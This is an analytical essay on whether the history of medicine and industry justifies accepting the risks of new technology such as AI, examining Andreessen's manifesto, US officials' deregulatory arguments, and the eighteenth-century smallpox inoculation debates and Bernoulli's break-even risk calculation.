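# Does past progress justify accepting technological risk? Historical arguments from medicine and industry

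## What the argument says and who makes it

Earlier technologies, above all in medicine and industry, injured and killed people while they were new, but they left later generations healthier and richer. Advocates of the argument from past progress conclude that people should accept the risks of the next technology as well. Investors, politicians and writers on economic growth all make this argument, in recent years mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). Schlott (2026), at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, called history "a helpful guide for what can often feel like unprecedented times" in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, whose title continues "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse".

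The practical issue is regulation. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). Officials in his administration have defended that policy partly by citing industrial history.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Advocates seldom spell out every step. Written in full, the argument looks like this:

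1. Past technologies did far more good than harm.
2. People found the harms and corrected them.
3. Caution, in the form of delays, bans and heavy regulation, cost lives.
4. The new technology resembles the old ones in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore people should accept the new technology's risks.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. The first is a claim about totals, so it needs long-run figures on life expectancy, child deaths and income, and some estimate of how much of the improvement technology caused. The second needs case histories that show when the first warning came, how long anyone took to act on it, how many people suffered in between, and whether engineers, insurers, courts or legislators solved the problem. The third needs a count of both the deaths that delay caused and the deaths that delay or regulation prevented. A list of good inventions that came too late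 leaves out the deaths prevented. History alone cannot settle the fourth premise, which depends on how fast the new technology can do damage, how bad the worst case is, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

Premises 2 and 3 are also in some tension. Where a law forced manufacturers to fix a dangerous product, the episode supports premise 2 but also shows a restriction doing good. The last step, from what happened to what people should accept, requires more than historical evidence. For example, a person can think electricity has been beneficial and still think the first electricians should have insulated their wires sooner.

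### Terms in the dispute

Net benefit is what remains of a technology's benefits after subtracting its harms. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, describes the car as a salesman might if he could mention only the harms, which included 39,254 American deaths in 2024, 7,080 of them pedestrians. Anyone would turn that offer down, yet nearly everyone lives with cars because the benefits are large too. Wittasek borrows the exercise from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who asked first-year law students to imagine a god offering to make everyone's life more pleasant if a thousand randomly chosen young people died each year. Almost every student refused. Calabresi then asked them how the gift differed from the car. One can conclude that the students were too timid, or that society accepted a terrible harm without ever quite deciding to. The pedestrian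 deaths show a further limit of the concept, since a positive total can hide the fact that some people are harmed for other people's gain.

A counterfactual is what would have happened without a particular technology, rule or event. If deaths from a disease were already halving every decade when a vaccine arrived, only the decline beyond that rate counts as the vaccine's effect.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a technology has a 99 per cent chance of saving one million lives and a 1 per cent chance of killing 200 million people. Its expected value is 0.99 × 1 million − 0.01 × 200 million, a loss of about one million lives, even though in 99 cases out of 100 a later historian would record a success.

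The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. Under the weak version, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, so a government may limit a suspected carcinogen in drinking water while studies continue. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, takes this form. The strong version forbids an activity until its promoters show that it is safe. A new pesticide, for example, stays off the market until its manufacturer shows that it does no harm. Scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 moved towards the strong version by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

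### Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known statement of the argument is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October of that year. Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The manifesto includes most of the argument's premises but, with many sentences beginning "We believe", presents them more as professions of faith than as findings.

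He supports the first premise with examples (the Green Revolution against starvation, electric light against darkness, vaccines against pandemics) and with the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth", arguing that technology is the only lasting source of growth. His one hard number, from the economist William Nordhaus, is that the creators of a technology capture about 2 per cent of its economic value and everyone else gets the other 98 per cent. That figure describes how people divide the gains and does not deduct injuries or pollution, so it cannot establish a net benefit.

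Andreessen believes there is no material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology", that more technology cannot solve. No historical record could prove this. A long run of solved problems makes it reasonable to expect more solutions, but it does not show that every future problem has one, or that the solution will come before the damage is done.

He uses his strongest language for the third premise. Any slowing of AI "will cost lives", he writes, and letting people die whom a suppressed AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He says the precautionary principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire" and that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, though the usual account traces it to West German environmental law of the 1970s. The remark about fire has some force against the strong version of the principle, since nobody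 could have shown in advance that fire was safe. It has very little force against the weak version, which would have allowed fire with precautions such as a hearth.

Andreessen defended the line about lives in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, an interview with the writer James Pethokoukis. He invoked the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who distinguished the seen effects of a policy from the unseen. People see the accident that a new machine causes but not the patient who dies because nobody developed a drug, and Andreessen holds that the second loss matters as much as the first. He is right that unseen losses count, and regulators can neglect them. But the accidents that a safety rule prevents are as invisible as the drugs that a safety rule delays. Both sides should therefore count unseen effects, and Bastiat's distinction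 doesn't establish whether a rule prevents more harm than it causes.

Andreessen says least about whether AI resembles earlier technologies. He presents it as the latest in a line of inventions, then calls it "a universal problem solver" that will set off an "intelligence takeoff". If that is right, AI is very different from electric light or air conditioning, and the greater the benefits he claims for it, the less we can infer about its dangers from older inventions.

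Other writers have argued about this premise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Their view would considerably strengthen premise 4, although their sense of "normal" still covers technologies that transform societies. On the other side, *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, a reply to Andreessen, argues that techno-optimism may have aged like the theories of early economists, which were often right for the economies they studied but wrong, sometimes disastrously, for later ones.

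### Official versions, 2025 and 2026

By early 2025 the argument had reached the White House. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance described AI as a new industrial revolution, "on par with the invention of the steam engine", and warned that overregulation could keep it from happening (Fortune, 2025). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic commentary, presents the speech as a choice of "permissionless innovation", the freedom to build without first getting approval, over regulation based on the precautionary principle. The steam engine comparison brings in both the first and fourth premises, and it measures only the size of the benefits.

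Two months later the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a case that rests almost entirely on the third premise. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, Kratsios (2025) said that at the end of 1972 the United States had 30 nuclear plants in operation, 55 under construction and more than 80 planned or on order. Over the past thirty years, he said, it had built three commercial reactors and closed ten. He added that nobody had walked on the Moon since 1972 and that passenger planes had become slower. "Stagnation was a choice," he said, and he blamed the well-intentioned rules of the 1970s, which he said had turned into an "ever-tightening ratchet". Reactor building did slow, but the speech does not address how much of the slowdown was due to the rules or what harm they averted.

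*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, uses the Industrial Revolution to make a slightly different argument, about countries' relative position. In the "Great Divergence" of its title, industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The paper compares this with the lead that some countries now have in AI, and presents deregulation as part of the route to American dominance. But a country can gain on its rivals through a technology that is dangerous to all of them, so even if the paper is right about divergence, that does not show that the risks are worth taking.

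### A strong form and a weak form

These texts make stronger and weaker versions of the argument from past progress. The philosopher Danaher draws a similar distinction in *Techno-Optimism* between strong and weak forms of optimism about technology. In the strong version of the argument, people should accept the risks of every new technology, while in the weak version, the burden of proof is on those who would restrict one. Andreessen's manifesto, which lists "risk management" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign against progress, is close to the strong version.

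The fullest official statement of the weak form appeared in July 2026 in *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report to the president by Kratsios (2026). He writes that American regulators are skilled at weighing the risks of action "but blind to the costs of inaction". He wants them to "price in the harms of stagnation", by which he means lost growth, patients who die waiting for a cure, and accidents that safer machines would have prevented. He also says that permissionless innovation is not "reckless development" and that prudence in broad deployment is wise. Developers, he says, should try out new technologies under controlled conditions so that regulators have evidence to write sensible rules from.

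Much of this is compatible with the weak precautionary principle, since a regulator can act on uncertain evidence of harm and also weigh the drawbacks of acting. The main conflict is over the burden of proof, which the weak form of the argument places on whoever wants to restrict a technology and the strong precautionary principle places on the developer. There is usually little evidence either way about a new technology, so whoever bears the burden loses, and the choice of who bears it can decide the case before anyone has examined the technology.

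Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, reaches a different conclusion from much the same history. He serialised his book online until October 2025, and MIT Press is to publish a revised version. The Roots of Progress' *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* summarises the book as a defence of technology as good because it promotes human well-being. *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter on "solutionism", his name for admitting the harms of progress and setting out to fix them, argues that a new problem does not cancel the advance that created it. Crawford concedes that in the past the fix often came only once the damage was obvious. He thinks that was justifiable when infectious disease and open flames were killing people at high rates anyway. He expects more foresight today and cites the tests that AI models undergo before release, though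 he does not say whether those tests are enough.

This is a substantial amendment. If high background mortality partly excused the old risks, that excuse weakens as life gets safer, and a rich and healthy society cannot simply copy the risk tolerance of a poor and sick one. Crawford also counts safety work as part of progress, so he takes the record to support spending time and money to reduce risks rather than merely accepting them.

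### Yglesias's objection

In his newsletter Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias describes what he calls "the Techno-Optimist's Fallacy", which starts from the true observation that technology has on balance been an immense source of human betterment and infers that each instance of it is good. He had been trying for months to write about the fallacy, but kept dropping the article because he doubted that anyone really believed it, until Andreessen's manifesto came out.

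Yglesias's first counterexample is fentanyl. Over about a decade, producers of this powerful opioid became much better at making and distributing it, which an economist would call a rise in productivity, and the result was bad. Selling it in shops nationwide with an advertising campaign would be worse. Pharmaceutical research is a great boon but still needs limits. His other example is cigarettes. It is good that people learned to dry herbs and make matches, but the cigarette "was not so great for humanity". Yglesias does not oppose growth. He thinks that activists in the 1970s wrongly crippled nuclear power, but he adds that the right amount of nuclear regulation is not zero.

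The objection logically defeats the strong form of the argument, because an average can be high while some of the items in it are terrible. A defender can make the weaker claim that if most technologies turned out well, the next one probably will too. That is fair, but it provides only a starting estimate, to be revised with specific evidence about the technology, and it doesn't account for how bad the exceptions are. The imaginary case of the 200 million deaths shows that a technology can be probably good and still not be worth the risk.

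One reader of the essay replied that Yglesias had mistaken the techno-optimist position. The reader wrote that techno-optimists think it is a bad idea to trust activists and government bureaucrats to decide which progress to allow, and that they do not believe all progress is good. Andreessen makes a similar point in his interview with Pethokoukis, complaining that officials had held up a SpaceX rocket over a threat to birds and that "there was no vote" on the trade-off. Crawford also leaves much of the judgement to the people who build the technology, but he presents it as a duty they have to ensure safety.

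The reply improves the argument, which now depends less on the net gains from vaccines and engines than on who has judged risks well (regulators, courts, companies, or buyers and sellers in a market). Showing that regulators have blundered is not enough, because the argument has to compare them with the alternatives, and the tobacco industry also made decisions about risk. Markets have particular difficulty with harm to people outside the transaction. Andreessen describes a willing buyer and a willing seller who both gain, which leaves out the 7,080 American pedestrians killed by drivers.

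## Smallpox inoculation and the calculation of acceptable risk

Inoculation, or variolation, meant giving someone smallpox on purpose. The operator took pus or scab from a smallpox patient and put it into the skin of a healthy person who had never had the disease. This usually caused a mild case followed by lifelong immunity, but some people died. Natural smallpox was killing about one person in thirteen in eighteenth-century Europe, so parents had to decide whether to expose a healthy child to a new and possibly fatal risk for a larger likely benefit. People on both sides collected figures and argued about them in print, so their reasoning can be checked.

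### Boston, 1721

Smallpox broke out in Boston in the spring of 1721. The minister Cotton Mather already knew about inoculation from Onesimus, an African man he held in slavery. In a letter that NBC Philadelphia quotes, Mather wrote that Onesimus had described the operation and "showed me in his arm the scar". The account matched one that the physician Emanuel Timonius had sent to the Royal Society in London from the Ottoman Empire. Mather urged Boston's physicians to try the method, but only Zabdiel Boylston agreed. The Partnership of Historic Bostons' *ANTI-VAXXERs and the smallpox debate of 1721* suggests that he may have agreed because he had barely survived smallpox himself.

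In late June Boylston inoculated his six-year-old son Thomas, an enslaved man named Jack, and Jack's son. None of the three was in a position to refuse. All recovered from mild cases, and Boylston then inoculated seven people who had asked for it. According to the Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, other doctors argued that the procedure was dangerous and against God's will. Some also distrusted it because slaves had recommended it, and feared that the slaves were plotting to kill their masters. On 21 July the selectmen, who governed the town, summoned Boylston.

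The best-qualified opponent was William Douglass, a physician who had studied at Edinburgh, Leiden, Paris and Utrecht. He held that the procedure was unproven and wrote about the African witnesses with open racial contempt, as the Christian History Institute's *Remedies from danger* recounts. Opponents also asked whether it was lawful to spread a deadly infection, whether the mild illness was really smallpox, and whether it gave immunity. Someone threw a grenade into Mather's house with a note promising to inoculate him with it, but the grenade failed to explode.

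These last questions were reasonable. In June 1721 the evidence in Boston consisted of a few people's testimony and some reports from abroad. Douglass was wrong to dismiss the testimony because it came from Africans, but right that nobody had yet shown the treatment to be safe. By the following spring there was much more evidence.

### Counting the dead

In England, James Jurin, a physician and the secretary of the Royal Society, was collecting similar figures. He got the idea from Thomas Nettleton, a Yorkshire physician who had counted 636 deaths among 3,405 cases of natural smallpox and none among the roughly sixty people he had inoculated. If inoculated smallpox had been as deadly as the natural disease, the chance of all sixty surviving would have been about four in a million.

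Jurin advertised for reports from anyone who had performed inoculations. The James Lind Library's article on him describes his precautions against bias. He asked for every case, not just the successes, and for patients' names so that he could follow up doubtful cases. Some patients who died after inoculation might already have caught smallpox naturally. Jurin counted those deaths against inoculation, so that its opponents could not accuse him of hiding them, and published the details for readers to judge.

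Boylston came to London and presented his own results to the Royal Society in 1726. Arthur Boylston and A. E. Williams (2008) compared the two men's figures in the James Lind Library. The last row of the table below adds the final English tally, which Jurin's successor published in 1729.

| | Natural smallpox | Inoculated smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1721–22 | 844 deaths in 5,759 cases (14.7%) | 6 deaths in 282 cases (2.1%) |
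| England, published 1726 | 2,848 deaths in 17,151 cases (16.6%) | 13 deaths in 624 cases (2.1%) |
| England, published 1729 | 16.5% | 17 deaths in 845 cases (2.0%) |

The second row assumes 14,303 English survivors of natural smallpox. Boylston and Williams print 19,303, apparently in error, because only the lower number fits their calculation that natural smallpox was 8.0 times as deadly as inoculation in England. For Boston the ratio was 6.9, but because only six inoculated people died there, the statistical range is wide, from 3.2 to 15. Some accounts give 287 people inoculated in Boston instead of 282, which hardly changes the death rate.

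Critics said the comparison was unfair because inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health, so their patients would have done better than average anyway. Boylston seems to have had this in mind when he announced in his book's title that he had inoculated "all sorts of persons", of all ages and constitutions. But the title is weak evidence that his patients were typical, so the criticism still needs to be tested.

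Selection could explain the whole difference only if the inoculators chose people who would have died of natural smallpox at about a seventh of the usual rate. They would most likely have done this, even by accident, by choosing patients of certain ages. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, fitted a curve to old records from Verona of smallpox deaths by age. On that curve, the death rate falls from about half of infected newborns to about 5 per cent in later childhood, then rises again in adults. If Verona is any guide, even a doctor who inoculated only children of the safest age would have been comparing a 2 per cent death rate from inoculation with about 5 per cent from natural smallpox. Choosing the healthiest of those children would have narrowed the gap further, by an amount nobody can now measure. So the critics may have been right that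 the sevenfold advantage was exaggerated, but only very heavy selection would have removed it.

The death count also overstated the risk of inoculation. Of the six people who died after Boylston inoculated them, at least four had already caught smallpox, according to American Heritage's *1721 two hundred seventy five years ago*. In that case, inoculation killed at most two people in 282, or 0.7 per cent. Douglass was apparently persuaded in the end, since he offered inoculation to his own patients when smallpox returned in 1730.

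Jurin noticed that a person who declined inoculation might never catch smallpox, so the death rate among the sick overstated the risk of declining. He therefore also calculated smallpox's share of all deaths, which was between one in fourteen and one in twelve, or 7 to 8 per cent. By that measure, inoculation looks about four times safer than declining it, rather than eight. This comparison still isn't quite right, because a death from inoculation came within weeks while a death from smallpox might be years away, and accounting for that difference required a model.

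### Bernoulli's model

Daniel Bernoulli, a mathematician who had trained as a physician and taught physics at Basel, calculated the risks and benefits of smallpox inoculation in a memoir that members of the Paris Academy of Sciences heard in April 1760. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) includes an English translation of most of the memoir and a commentary by Sally Blower, who builds mathematical models of epidemics.

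Bernoulli divided the people of each age into the susceptible, who had never had smallpox, and the immune, who had caught it and survived. He assumed that one in eight susceptible people catches smallpox each year, whatever their age, and that one in eight of those who catch it dies. He also assumed that nobody catches it twice and that other diseases kill susceptible and immune people at the same rate.

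For deaths from all causes, Bernoulli used a table that the astronomer Edmond Halley had compiled from records in Breslau. He took 1,300 newborns, of whom 1,000 reach their first birthday. Over that year the number of susceptible children falls from 1,300 to 896, an average of 1,098. An eighth of these, 137, catch smallpox, and an eighth of those, about 17, die. The other 283 deaths have other causes.

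Without smallpox, 1,017 children would have reached the age of one. Other diseases kill 133 of every 1,000 children in the second year, so 135 of the 1,017 would have died, leaving 882 alive at two instead of the actual 855. Bernoulli repeated this calculation for each year of age. At twenty-five, he had 644 survivors without smallpox and 565 with it. He then added up the years each generation would live, 38,706 without smallpox and 34,605 with it, and divided each total by 1,300. This gave a life expectancy at birth of 29 years 9 months without the disease and 26 years 7 months with it.

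Dietz and Heesterbeek found a formula that replaces most of this arithmetic:

L0 = L(1 − c·x)/(1 − c)

L is life expectancy at birth with smallpox, and L0 is life expectancy at birth without it. The case fatality, c, is the share of infected people who die, and x is the share of the whole population still susceptible, about 19 per cent on Bernoulli's assumptions.

The formula is easier to trust once one sees where it comes from. In a world without smallpox, an average life of L0 years splits into two parts: the years before the person would have caught smallpox, and the years after. Smallpox does not touch the first part, which is the time people spend susceptible and equals x·L. It removes a fraction c of the second part, because that fraction of infected people die and lose all their remaining years. So L = x·L + (1 − c)(L0 − x·L), and solving for L0 gives the formula. With L = 26.58 years,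 c = 0.125 and x = 0.19, it gives

L0 = 26.58 × (1 − 0.02375)/0.875 = 29.66 years,

or about 29 years 8 months, a month less than Bernoulli got from his yearly sums.

Bernoulli acknowledged that his two constants were guesses, and he asked doctors to keep registers of their smallpox patients' ages and deaths so that someone could replace those guesses. Dietz and Heesterbeek, working from deaths in The Hague between 1755 and 1769, estimate that the risk of infection in fact peaked at about age seven. The case fatality also varied widely from place to place. Bernoulli reported epidemics that killed a third of those infected and others that killed one in forty.

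### The break-even risk

Suppose inoculation kills a share r of newborns at once and protects the rest from smallpox for good. Their average life is then (1 − r)L0. Inoculating and not inoculating give the same expected length of life when (1 − r)L0 = L, which means

r = 1 − L/L0.

This is the break-even risk, and writers on AI have since used the same formula for a very different purpose. Bernoulli's totals give 1 − 34,605/38,706, or 10.6 per cent. He expressed it as 100 deaths among 943 children, and wrote that inoculation did more good than harm as long as it killed fewer than that. The figure is lower than one in eight, the death rate from smallpox itself, because children killed by inoculation at birth lose their whole lives, whereas victims of natural smallpox have usually lived for a few years first.

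Inoculation killed about 2 per cent of patients in Boston and England, a fifth of the break-even risk. At that rate, it would have raised average life by just over two and a half years, to about 29 years 2 months. Bernoulli assumed a risk of 1 in 200 and called this the very worst case. That was optimistic compared with the early records, but operators had improved since the 1720s. In *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, a popular article of June 1760, he cited the London inoculation hospital, which had lost 1 patient in 593 over four years. He pointed out that about 1 four-year-old in 660 would die in any given fortnight anyway, so inoculation might be adding no risk at all. This goes too far if the hospital, like other inoculators, turned away the sick, because its patients should then have died less often than ordinary children.

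There are two reasons to be careful with the fivefold margin. First, the break-even figure is for newborns, but inoculators mostly treated older children and adults. Bernoulli conceded that inoculation might be more dangerous for newborns, though he thought nobody had shown it. Second, the margin depends on how deadly the local smallpox was. A doctor in Basel told Bernoulli that scarcely one patient in twenty was dying in the epidemic then under way. At that fatality rate, the break-even risk falls to about 4 per cent, only twice the death rate in the early trials.

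### D'Alembert's objections

The mathematician Jean d'Alembert, scientific editor of the French *Encyclopédie*, criticised the memoir before the Academy in November 1760. He favoured inoculation but disputed that a longer average life is enough to show that a person ought to take the risk.

One of D'Alembert's objections concerned timing. Suppose a man of thirty can expect to live thirty more years, or thirty-four if he is inoculated, at a 1 in 200 risk of death. D'Alembert said that the man, while in good health, stakes his life within a single month for four extra years at the end of it, when he will be less able to enjoy them. He put this into symbols in a note that he published with the criticism in 1761, and which is an appendix to the English translation of his *On the Duration of Life* (1768). If a is the number of years a person can expect and 1/n is the risk, the expected loss is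 a/n years and the gain is c years (c here is not the case fatality). He argued that the two are not directly comparable, because the loss should count for more since it is near, and the gain for less since it is distant and comes with the infirmities of age. He thought nobody could say how much more or less.

D'Alembert was right that someone might not value a year now and a year forty years later equally. But he misdescribed the gain from inoculation as four years added to the end of every life. Inoculation added nothing to most lives and several decades to the lives of those whom smallpox would have killed young, so much of the gain he called distant would have come in the middle of life. Bernoulli had seen that the benefit could be described as a great deal for the few who are saved or as a little for the whole generation, and he expected the first description to interest more people.

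D'Alembert's other objection is harder to answer. In 1768 he described a lottery in which half the players die at once and the other half live to a hundred. The average player gets fifty years, more than most people can expect, but he asked who would buy a ticket. He also described a world in which smallpox is the only fatal disease and people live fifty years on average. Inoculation there kills one person in five, and the rest live to a hundred. He doubted that anyone would volunteer, even though inoculation raises the average life to eighty years and its 20 per cent risk is well below the break-even risk of 50 per cent.

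D'Alembert, in *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities*, extended this doubt to expected value in general. He would prefer an even chance of 1,000 écus to one chance in 2,000 of a million, although both are worth 500 on average. Many people would agree, without making any mistake in arithmetic. The break-even risk is therefore best understood as the highest risk acceptable to someone who cares only about expected years of life. A more cautious person will want the actual risk to be well below it, and how far below depends on preference, which the formula does not settle. A risk of 1 in 593 is about a sixtieth of the break-even risk, so even a very cautious person might accept it, but the case was less clear at 2 per cent.

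D'Alembert proposed his own standard. He estimated that in Paris at least 1 in 3,000 of the people who had never had smallpox died of it every month. If inoculation killed no more than 1 in 3,000, he said, its danger was nothing, since waiting a month was just as risky. By this measure, the 2 per cent risk of the 1720s was the same as the risk of waiting five years, and the London hospital's figure was the same as the risk of waiting about five months.

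The lottery also separates the interests of the state from those of the citizen. A government that loses one citizen in five and keeps the others healthy to a hundred has gained, whichever citizens die, but each citizen cares greatly about being among the survivors. D'Alembert asked whether any legislator would have the right to impose such a bargain, and insisted that the two interests be calculated separately. Bernoulli had combined them. He argued that even at the break-even risk the state would profit from inoculation, because the deaths would fall on infants "useless to the State" and the survivors would be of working age. On his figures, 576 people out of 1,300 would then reach twenty-five, compared with 565 without inoculation, although 91 fewer would reach their first birthday. He concluded that both princes and fathers should promote inoculation, but this does not follow for the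 father of one of the 91.

Bernoulli never properly replied to d'Alembert's criticisms. In his 1765 additions to the memoir, he addressed a lesser question d'Alembert had raised, how many living people had not yet had smallpox. In 1768 he told the mathematician Leonhard Euler that he had decided to read nothing more by d'Alembert. Dietz and Heesterbeek agree with Bernoulli that many of the criticisms were unreasonable, but note that by not reading them he missed a good alternative method, which works for any cause of death and not just for diseases that leave survivors immune.

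His popular article already contained the nearest thing to an answer. Suppose that fourteen classes of disease, including smallpox, each cause an equal share of deaths, and that each has its own inoculation, which kills 1 person in 100. Someone who refuses every immediate risk for the sake of a later benefit must refuse all fourteen inoculations and remains exposed to every disease. Accepting them all gives a probability of 0.99^14, or about 87 per cent, of surviving them and then living to old age. The inoculations kill the other 13 per cent, about half the share of people who already died in their first year of life. This is a strong argument against refusing every such risk. The example also shows how quickly small risks add up, which matters if people accept one new technology after another because each seems safe enough on its own.

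### The danger to neighbours

Inoculation also put other people at risk, because inoculated people had real smallpox and could pass it on. Those who caught it from them got the natural disease, with its natural death rate. Bernoulli tried to measure this danger. He estimated that universal inoculation would produce 13 inoculated cases for every 8 natural cases then occurring, and that each inoculated case would be 13 times milder and 4 times less contagious than a natural one. Multiplying 8 by 13 and by 4 and then dividing by 13 gives 32, so he concluded that natural smallpox spread 32 times as much infection as universal inoculation would.

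This calculation assumes away the hardest case, in which inoculated people infect others. Few people are left to infect if everyone is inoculated, but if only one family in a street is, the neighbours bear a risk without any benefit. Dietz and Heesterbeek estimate that people who caught smallpox and survived lived another 39 years or so on average. With a case fatality of one in eight, each infection therefore reduced the neighbour's life expectancy by nearly five years, if they would otherwise have escaped the disease. The person inoculated at a 2 per cent risk gained about two and a half years, so one such infection for every two inoculations would have cancelled the whole benefit.

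In London, the real loss was smaller because most neighbours would have caught smallpox sooner or later anyway. Elsewhere it could be larger. Blower cites studies of English records which found that smallpox was always present in the big cities, reached towns of about 4,000 people every five years or so, and caused no epidemics in small rural communities. A villager's yearly risk was far below one in eight. Inoculation that was sensible in London could therefore be reckless in a village, where the break-even risk was much lower and an inoculator could start an outbreak that would not otherwise have happened.

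Vaccination, which Edward Jenner introduced in 1796, removed most of this dilemma. He used cowpox, a milder disease that also protects against smallpox, so vaccinating a child could not spread smallpox. Widespread vaccination even protected the unvaccinated. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that once about 80 per cent of people are immune from birth, smallpox can no longer sustain itself, and the rest are safe as well. England made vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1979. Part of the dilemma returned in the early 2000s, when Americans debated whether to vaccinate the public in case terrorists used smallpox in an attack. Critics said that the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits. If nobody is catching smallpox, L and L0 are equal and the break-even risk is zero, so only the chance of an attack could justify any risk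 from the vaccine.

### Why people could measure this gamble

Jurin and Bernoulli could make these calculations because they knew a good deal about the danger of not inoculating. London's bills of mortality, the published lists of deaths and their causes, gave Jurin usable smallpox figures going back to 1667. People also regarded the disease as more or less inescapable, and few thought of refusing inoculation as the safe choice. Eriksen (2013) argues in *Cure or Protection?* that for most of the century inoculation was meant to get people safely through an illness they expected to have anyway.

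People learned about the risk of inoculation from many small trials. Boylston began with three people, went on to seven more, and reached 282 only after he had seen how the first ones fared. If the early inoculations had gone badly, a few patients would have died, and the town could have stopped him. Physicians, surgeons, apothecaries and lay women all over England were also inoculating, by somewhat different methods, so the results did not depend on one operator's skill or luck. Each trial showed within about a month whether the patient had survived, which left little room for dispute. Immunity took longer to confirm, but repeated epidemics tested that too.

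Even so, Boylston was guessing when he inoculated his son, because he had no figures to consult. The figures that later justified the practice existed only because he and others had gone ahead without them. D'Alembert thought the calculations were premature, but he wanted inoculation to continue, with exact records of who died at each age, since there was no other way to learn the risk. This was reasonable advice for a treatment that could be tried on one person at a time, provided the inoculated stayed away from their neighbours while they were infectious.

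## What medicine and industry gained, and what produced the gains

An eighteenth-century newborn lived about 27 years on average, according to Bernoulli's figures. The world average today is about 73. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before the age of five, and now fewer than four in a hundred do. Average income, adjusted for prices, is roughly fourteen times what it was in 1820. The early figures involve a lot of guesswork, especially for Asia and Africa, but no plausible correction would reverse the trend.

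Life expectancy at birth rose quickly in the United States. Between 1850 and 1950, it increased from 39.5 to 69 years among white people and from 23 to 60.8 years among everyone else, according to figures cited in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2018).

The first premise of the argument from past progress therefore looks sound as a claim about totals. But people who use the argument also credit technology with the improvement, often meaning technology that inventors and companies were free to develop as they liked. Whether they are right depends on what lengthened people's lives, which historians and economists have disputed for half a century.

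### Vaccines since 1974

The strongest evidence for medical progress comes from recent decades. In 1974 the World Health Organization launched a programme to bring routine vaccines to every country. The share of infants worldwide who receive the full course of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough has since risen from below 5 per cent to 84 per cent. Epidemiologists estimate that vaccines against fourteen diseases prevented 154 million deaths between June 1974 and May 2024, including 146 million among children under five. Measles vaccine accounts for about 94 million of the total. The estimate excludes smallpox, the most famous success of vaccination.

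The estimate of 154 million lives saved compares actual mortality with a modelled world in which nobody had received any of these vaccines since 1974. On that comparison, vaccination accounts for 40 per cent of the worldwide fall in infant mortality and 52 per cent of the fall in Africa. The counterfactual is extreme, because parents and governments would surely have responded to the epidemics in other ways. The modellers also could not carry every uncertainty through to the final totals. But even if the true number were half the estimate, vaccines would have saved 77 million lives.

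Laboratories and manufacturers developed the vaccines. In poor countries, governments and international agencies then paid for most of them and organised their delivery, so the 154 million lives saved are evidence for the value of both invention and public health programmes.

### McKeown's thesis

The great fall in mortality in Europe and North America came earlier, when doctors could cure very little. Thomas McKeown, a British physician and historian of medicine, made this the centre of his work. His best example was tuberculosis, whose death rate in England and Wales had been falling for about a century when streptomycin, the first effective drug, became available in the late 1940s. McKeown calculated that the drug roughly halved the number of tuberculosis deaths between 1948 and 1971, but reduced them by only about 3 per cent over the whole period from 1848 to 1971.

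According to a commentary from the Milbank Memorial Fund, the sociologists John and Sonja McKinlay wondered whether the same was true of the United States. In 1977 they estimated that medical measures against the main infectious diseases explained at most 3.5 per cent of the decline in American mortality since 1900.

Having set aside medicine as an explanation, McKeown also doubted that sanitation could explain much, since many of the declining diseases spread through the air. He concluded that people were living longer mainly because they were eating better. He reached this conclusion by elimination, with little direct evidence about diets. Colgrove (2002), in *The McKeown thesis*, writes that later research largely discredited McKeown's conclusions, though the question he asked remains important. His claim that most of the decline in mortality came before effective drugs has held up much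 better than his claim about food.

Smallpox is an exception even to the first claim. Davenport (2020) credits isolation, inoculation and above all vaccination with a significant part in the improvement of English towns after about 1750 (*Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*).

Davenport also describes a cause that neither doctors nor engineers controlled. Scarlet fever seems to have become more dangerous in the 1830s, probably because the bacterium changed, and by the 1860s it was causing about 15 per cent of all deaths at ages one to four in England and Wales. In the 1880s its share was under 4 per cent. She considers its decline a major reason more young children survived after 1870. If she is right, part of the Victorian gain was luck, which gives no reason to expect similar gains from the next technology. Part of the misery of the 1840s would likewise have been bad luck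 rather than the fault of industry.

### The dispute over clean water

In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated how much clean water had reduced deaths in thirteen American cities, which had started filtering or chlorinating their water at different dates in the early twentieth century. If deaths fell more in a city that had begun treating its water than in cities that had not, clean water was the likely reason. Cutler and Miller found that filtration lowered total mortality by 15 per cent and infant mortality by 35 per cent. They concluded that clean water explained 43 per cent of the fall in mortality in those cities between 1900 and 1936.

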